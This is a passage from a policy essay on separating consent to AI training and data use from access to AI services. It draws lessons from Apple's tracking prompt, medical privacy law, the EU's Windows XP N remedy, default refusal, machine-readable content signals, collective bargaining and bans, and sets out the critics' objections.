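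When refusing is free, many people refuse, but far from all. Adjust, which measures app advertising, found that 35% of people who saw Apple's tracking prompt agreed in the second quarter of 2025, up from 16% in May 2021, according to IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall*. AppsFlyer, a rival firm, reported higher rates in 2025, just under 51% in France and 47% in Germany, according to IT Brief UK. Each firm's data covers only some apps. The share of all iPhone users who agree is probably lower, because people who have blocked all such requests in their phone's settings never see the prompt. Even so, these rates are far below the 99% who accepted tracking on the German news site, where refusing cost money.

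An AI rule shouldn't copy Apple's ban on rewards, because such a ban would outlaw OpenAI's offer of free tokens to developers who share their traffic. That offer gave developers one of the clearest choices in this field.

American medical privacy law applies the same principle. A hospital or insurer may not deny a patient treatment, payment, enrolment or eligibility for benefits because she won't authorise other uses of her records. The main exception is research, where a hospital may refuse to treat someone within a clinical trial unless she lets the researchers use her data. Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces the official reasoning that permitting this use is part of deciding to get care through a trial.

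That exception makes sense because a trial can't be run without data. An AI company could have a similar claim for an experimental chatbot that it offers only to study how people use it. But a company could abuse such an exception by calling an ordinary chatbot a "research preview" for years, so the exception would need a time limit and a cap on the number of users.

Hospitals can use records for treatment, payment and their own operations without authorisation. European chatbot companies have much more room to act without consent because they can rely on legitimate interests, so a rule against withholding service would have to protect people who object as well as people who refuse consent. It would also have to cover individual features, because Google could otherwise keep someone's Gemini account open but disconnect her mailbox, as it does now when she turns off "Keep activity".

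### Selling Windows without the media player

The European Commission's 2004 order against Microsoft is a well-known attempt to separate two tied products. Microsoft had 90 days to offer a version of Windows that lacked its media player but otherwise performed equally well. According to Economides and Lianos (2010), it also couldn't undermine that version by charging more for it, offering a discount on Windows and the player together, or threatening computer makers who chose it. Microsoft didn't have to charge less for the version without the player, because most rival media players were free.

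The Commission expected computers to still come with media players, but with computer makers choosing the player for their customers. This was so that bundles would "reflect what consumers want, and not what Microsoft imposes", according to a statement carried by Out-Law.

Microsoft charged the same price for both versions. In nine months, European shops ordered 1,787 copies of the new one, Windows XP N, while Microsoft sold 35.5 million copies of the full version, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Begins Defense of Self Against EU*. That is about one in 20,000, and shops may not have sold them all. Reuters' *EU hearing opens on Microsoft antitrust challenge* (2006) reports that Microsoft's lawyer told the court no computer maker had shipped it. The French retailer Fnac, which had placed 46% of the orders, saw no demand for it.

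Microsoft said it had been punished for failing to sell something nobody wanted. A lawyer for its rivals replied, in the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft Cites 'Errors' by EU Antitrust Panel*, that the lack of sales showed how firmly Microsoft held the market. Pate (2008), a former head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, gives a simpler explanation in *The Thirteenth Chime of the Clock*, which is that nobody rational buys a product that does less for the same price. Pate adds that the remedy didn't fit the harm. The Commission complained that rival players couldn't reach customers, but its remedy was for customers who didn't want Microsoft's player, and they could already ignore it.

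Windows XP N is a weaker precedent against separating AI training than it looks. Someone who bought it gave up a media player and got nothing in return. Someone who refuses training gets the same chatbot and keeps her chats out of the next model, so an equal price is a good deal for her. She also objects to having had to accept the training, and a real option to refuse fixes that. Pate's objection applies much better to the harm that worried Condorelli and Padilla, in which a company uses its customers' data to keep rivals out of another market, because the rivals are no better off if most customers still agree.

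The case also shows that sales are a poor measure of whether people have a choice. Economides and Lianos make this point about the American case, where the order gave computer makers the option to hide Microsoft's programs, though few used it. In a later European case about its browser, Microsoft offered a way to turn Internet Explorer off instead of a separate edition of Windows. A switch suits AI training better too, because nobody has to stock a second product.

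An equivalent alternative may be harder to secure when it costs money. The company can set a fee that few people will pay, or run the alternative on an older model. A rule would therefore need to cover quality and price, and someone would have to check both regularly.

### Making refusal the preset

If silence counts as a refusal, people who never open their settings stay out of training. This helps the 27% of Meta users in noyb's survey who hadn't heard of the company's plans, but it also loses data from people who wouldn't have minded and never open their settings. *Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* attributes the gap between opt-in and opt-out systems to people's tendency to keep the default, and warns that lower profits could reduce the quality of what media companies offer.

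A company can avoid both errors by asking everyone once, with nothing preselected, and treating a closed window as a no. The default then affects only people who don't answer. Companies could wear people down by asking every week, but the Digital Markets Act limits gatekeepers to one request a year for the same purpose. iPhone users can also block tracking requests from all apps in advance.

Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, propose making refusal the default for AI outputs too. When someone asks for music in a named artist's style, software would check a registry of permissions and treat any artist who isn't listed as having refused. In their example, a user asks for "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. Grimes lets people use her voice with their own recordings but not with other people's songs, so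 the system declines and suggests a request she would permit.

This is more precise than a yes or no to training, and it could stop the unwanted imitation that worries voice actors. It wouldn't help the owner of the kettle site, because nobody asks for an answer in her style. Hutiri and colleagues, who work at Sony AI, also expect famous artists to benefit most, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear who should own or run the registry.

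### Preferences that software can read

A website owner can't answer a pop-up from every AI company, so she needs to state her preferences once in a form that crawlers can read. Robots.txt by itself only covers crawling, but newer proposals also cover how the content is used afterwards. Cloudflare's "content signals" have separate entries for search, AI answers and training. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is drafting a common vocabulary for such preferences. An owner could then allow search but refuse training.

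These signals are easily separated from the work they protect. Lee and colleagues describe an image dataset whose builders collected each picture's address and caption but ignored the page where it appeared. If a photographer's pictures are stored on a hosting company's server, a refusal on her own site is lost at this step. Copyright notices in captions, pictures and file data also hardly overlapped, so a developer who checked only one of these places would miss most of the notices found in the others.

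Crawlers can also ignore the signals. Hutiri and colleagues cite evidence that compliance falls as the instructions get stricter, and that some bots pose as others with more access. The law has to require companies to follow people's preferences, and someone has to check that they do.

A company can obey a rule and still exploit its definitions. Cooper and Arnao (2026), in *UK Competition and Markets Authority Consultation on Google's General Search Services*, warned that because an early draft of the British rule covered grounding in search but not training, Google would have a reason to call grounding "training". The final rule covers both, but the line between them is blurry and moves as techniques change. They also cite an internal Google presentation from 2024, disclosed in the American search case. It recommended bundling several uses under one control and giving publishers no control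 over grounding, so that Google could make money from grounding later.

One proposal would base publishers' controls on results they can see, such as whether Google reproduces their words, how much it shows and whether it links to them. That is a good rule for AI answers, but it can't work for training, which leaves no visible trace on a results page. A publisher who refuses training would still depend on audits.

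### Bargaining as a group

None of these rules solves the problem of the ten kettle sites, because each site loses readers by refusing alone. If the owners could refuse together, Google would have to do without them or pay. The AI answer took 400 visits a day from the ten sites. If a visit earns one cent, the owners would want at least €4 a day for a licence, and Google would agree only if the answer was worth more than that to it. Otherwise, the answer was destroying value, and a joint refusal would be the better outcome.

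A group can also handle consent for its members. Hutiri and colleagues point out that nobody can opt every copy of their work out of every AI system, and that earlier research recommended collective consent for this reason. The music industry already has ways to manage rights in songs that may involve several singers, a songwriter and a producer.

Joint refusal by competitors looks a lot like a cartel, so a law would usually have to allow it. Companies can also withdraw instead of negotiating, as Meta did when it removed news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada after the country passed a law in 2023 to make large platforms pay for it. Big publishers may dominate the negotiations too. Cooper and Arnao warned the CMA against satisfying them in ways that harm libraries, archives and other sites that don't compete with Google and only want people to find them.

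Compulsory licensing, which Cohen and Davies propose, would stop a company from getting publishers to give in one at a time. But it would replace consent with payment, since publishers could not refuse. That exchange is reasonable for weather reports but poor for someone's private letters.

Chatbot users are harder to organise because most of them have little money at stake. A consumer association could still negotiate the wording of the question or the size of a fee for all of them.

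### Forbidding a use

Bans are appropriate for uses of data that harm people who were never asked for consent. Apple forbids apps from using health data, school data or children's data to target advertising, even if the user agrees. It also lets third-party keyboards, which can see everything a person types, collect typing activity only to improve that person's keyboard. Google similarly bans developers from using Workspace data to train general models.

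A ban takes a benefit away from people who would have gained from the exchange, like two of the three chatbot users in the earlier example. It is therefore a poor tool for ordinary chats but a much better one for mailboxes, where most of the words belong to other people.

Companies get around bans through definitions and exceptions. A rule against "training" might not cover saved memories, and OpenAI's promise about connected mailboxes has an exception for replies. Apple and Google can also rewrite their own rules or exempt their own services from them, while a law is harder to change.

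### The critics' case

Critics of these rules expect free services to disappear. Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026), in *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, tested a version of this claim. They compared similar apps in Apple's store and in Google Play, which had no such rule, over the eighteen months around April 2021, when Apple's rule took effect. Relative to Google Play, the number of new apps in Apple's store fell by about 16% and the number withdrawn rose by about 7%. New releases fell right after the change and recovered within weeks. Developers moved slightly from advertising towards payments, and users' ratings held up.

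Cheyre and colleagues conclude that developers adapted instead of leaving. That seems right, although the fall in new apps was larger than their own threshold for a trivial effect. They also couldn't see developers' profits. A developer who lost money on iPhones may have neglected the Android version too, which would hide some of the damage.

Chatbots cost far more to run than most apps, so the threat is more believable for them. But companies get more than training data from the free versions, which also attract future subscribers. Google could afford to run its free API tier in Europe without using the data.

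The critics also predict weaker models. If only a third of users agreed to training, a chatbot with 100 million users would still have conversations from about 33 million of them, which is probably plenty for common tasks in English. But the people who agree may differ from those who refuse, and a company would have to pay for the kinds of conversation it was missing.

Small languages are the critics' best example. Suppose a chatbot has ten million users who write in French and 10,000 who write in Breton. If 35% agree, the company keeps 3.5 million French speakers and 3,500 Breton speakers. The loss hardly affects the model's French, but it could badly affect its Breton, because the model still learns something from every Breton conversation. The company or a government could pay Breton speakers for conversations and recordings, which would cost little for so few people. Requiring them all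 to contribute in order to use a chatbot puts the burden of improving its Breton on the people with the fewest alternatives.

The hardest objection to answer is that a consent rule would favor established companies. A company that trained on everyone's chats for years keeps its models when the rules change, while a newcomer has to ask users for permission. Hutiri and colleagues note that a trained model can also produce synthetic data for the next one, so the advantage can outlast the original chats. A rule could reduce this advantage by requiring companies to ask again before reusing stored chats. Exempting small companies would also help newcomers, but their users would lose the protection.

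### What each kind of request needs

| Requirement | Chats for training | Web pages for AI | Data for access to a model | Agent permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question | Needed | Impractical for each site | Needed | Needed for storage and training |
| No loss of service | Needed | Needed | Needed where there is no other way in | Only for access the task doesn't require |
| Equivalent alternative | The same chatbot | The ordinary search listing | The same model at the normal price | A manual way to do the step |
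| Refusal as the preset | Needed if people don't answer | Open to dispute | Needed | Needed |
| Machine-readable signals | Little use | Needed | Little use | Little use so far |
| Collective bargaining | Some use | Needed for replaceable content | Little use | Little use |
| Ban | Other people's private messages | Rarely | End users' data without their agreement | Training on mailbox contents |

For chats, asking about training separately and barring companies from removing features when users refuse would mostly separate the request from the service. Chatbot companies can do both at little expense, as OpenAI's separate settings suggest. Websites need signals that cover each use, protection from retaliation in search rankings, such as the CMA now requires, and some way to bargain together. None of these rules can remove a person's data from a finished model or recall copies of a page already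 in public datasets.

Access to a model is different because trading data for a discount can be fair. The developer must still be able to buy the same model at the normal price, and her users must have a say before their leases go to OpenAI. If she can't ask them, she shouldn't be able to trade their data for the discount. A student who can't afford the normal price would still have little choice unless she got a free allowance that didn't require sharing data.

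Some access has no normal price. In OpenAI's "Trusted Access" programmes, for example, the company may still train on a user's data after the user turns training off. The company has a good reason to monitor those sessions for misuse, but monitoring doesn't require training a general model on them. A rule against withholding the service from people who refuse training would be most useful here, because a researcher who needs that model for her work can't just switch to a weaker one.

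An agent can't answer an email it isn't allowed to read, so a rule against withholding the service from people who refuse access can't apply to access the task requires. Apple already makes this distinction for phone apps. An app that posts photos may not insist on using the microphone, and if someone won't share her location, Apple wants the app to let her type an address where possible. Apple also prefers that apps use a "picker", which lets the user select one photo without showing the app the rest. A mail picker would let the woman in Lyon share only the dentist's email. For longer jobs, permissions limited to the task would restrict the agent to what it needs.

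These limits don't work well for agents that control a browser, since a website usually can't tell the agent from its signed-in user. They also fail when the task involves someone else's private words. If a user asks her agent to answer her brother's angry email, the agent has to read the email, and he has no say in that. A ban could still stop the provider from training on what he wrote.
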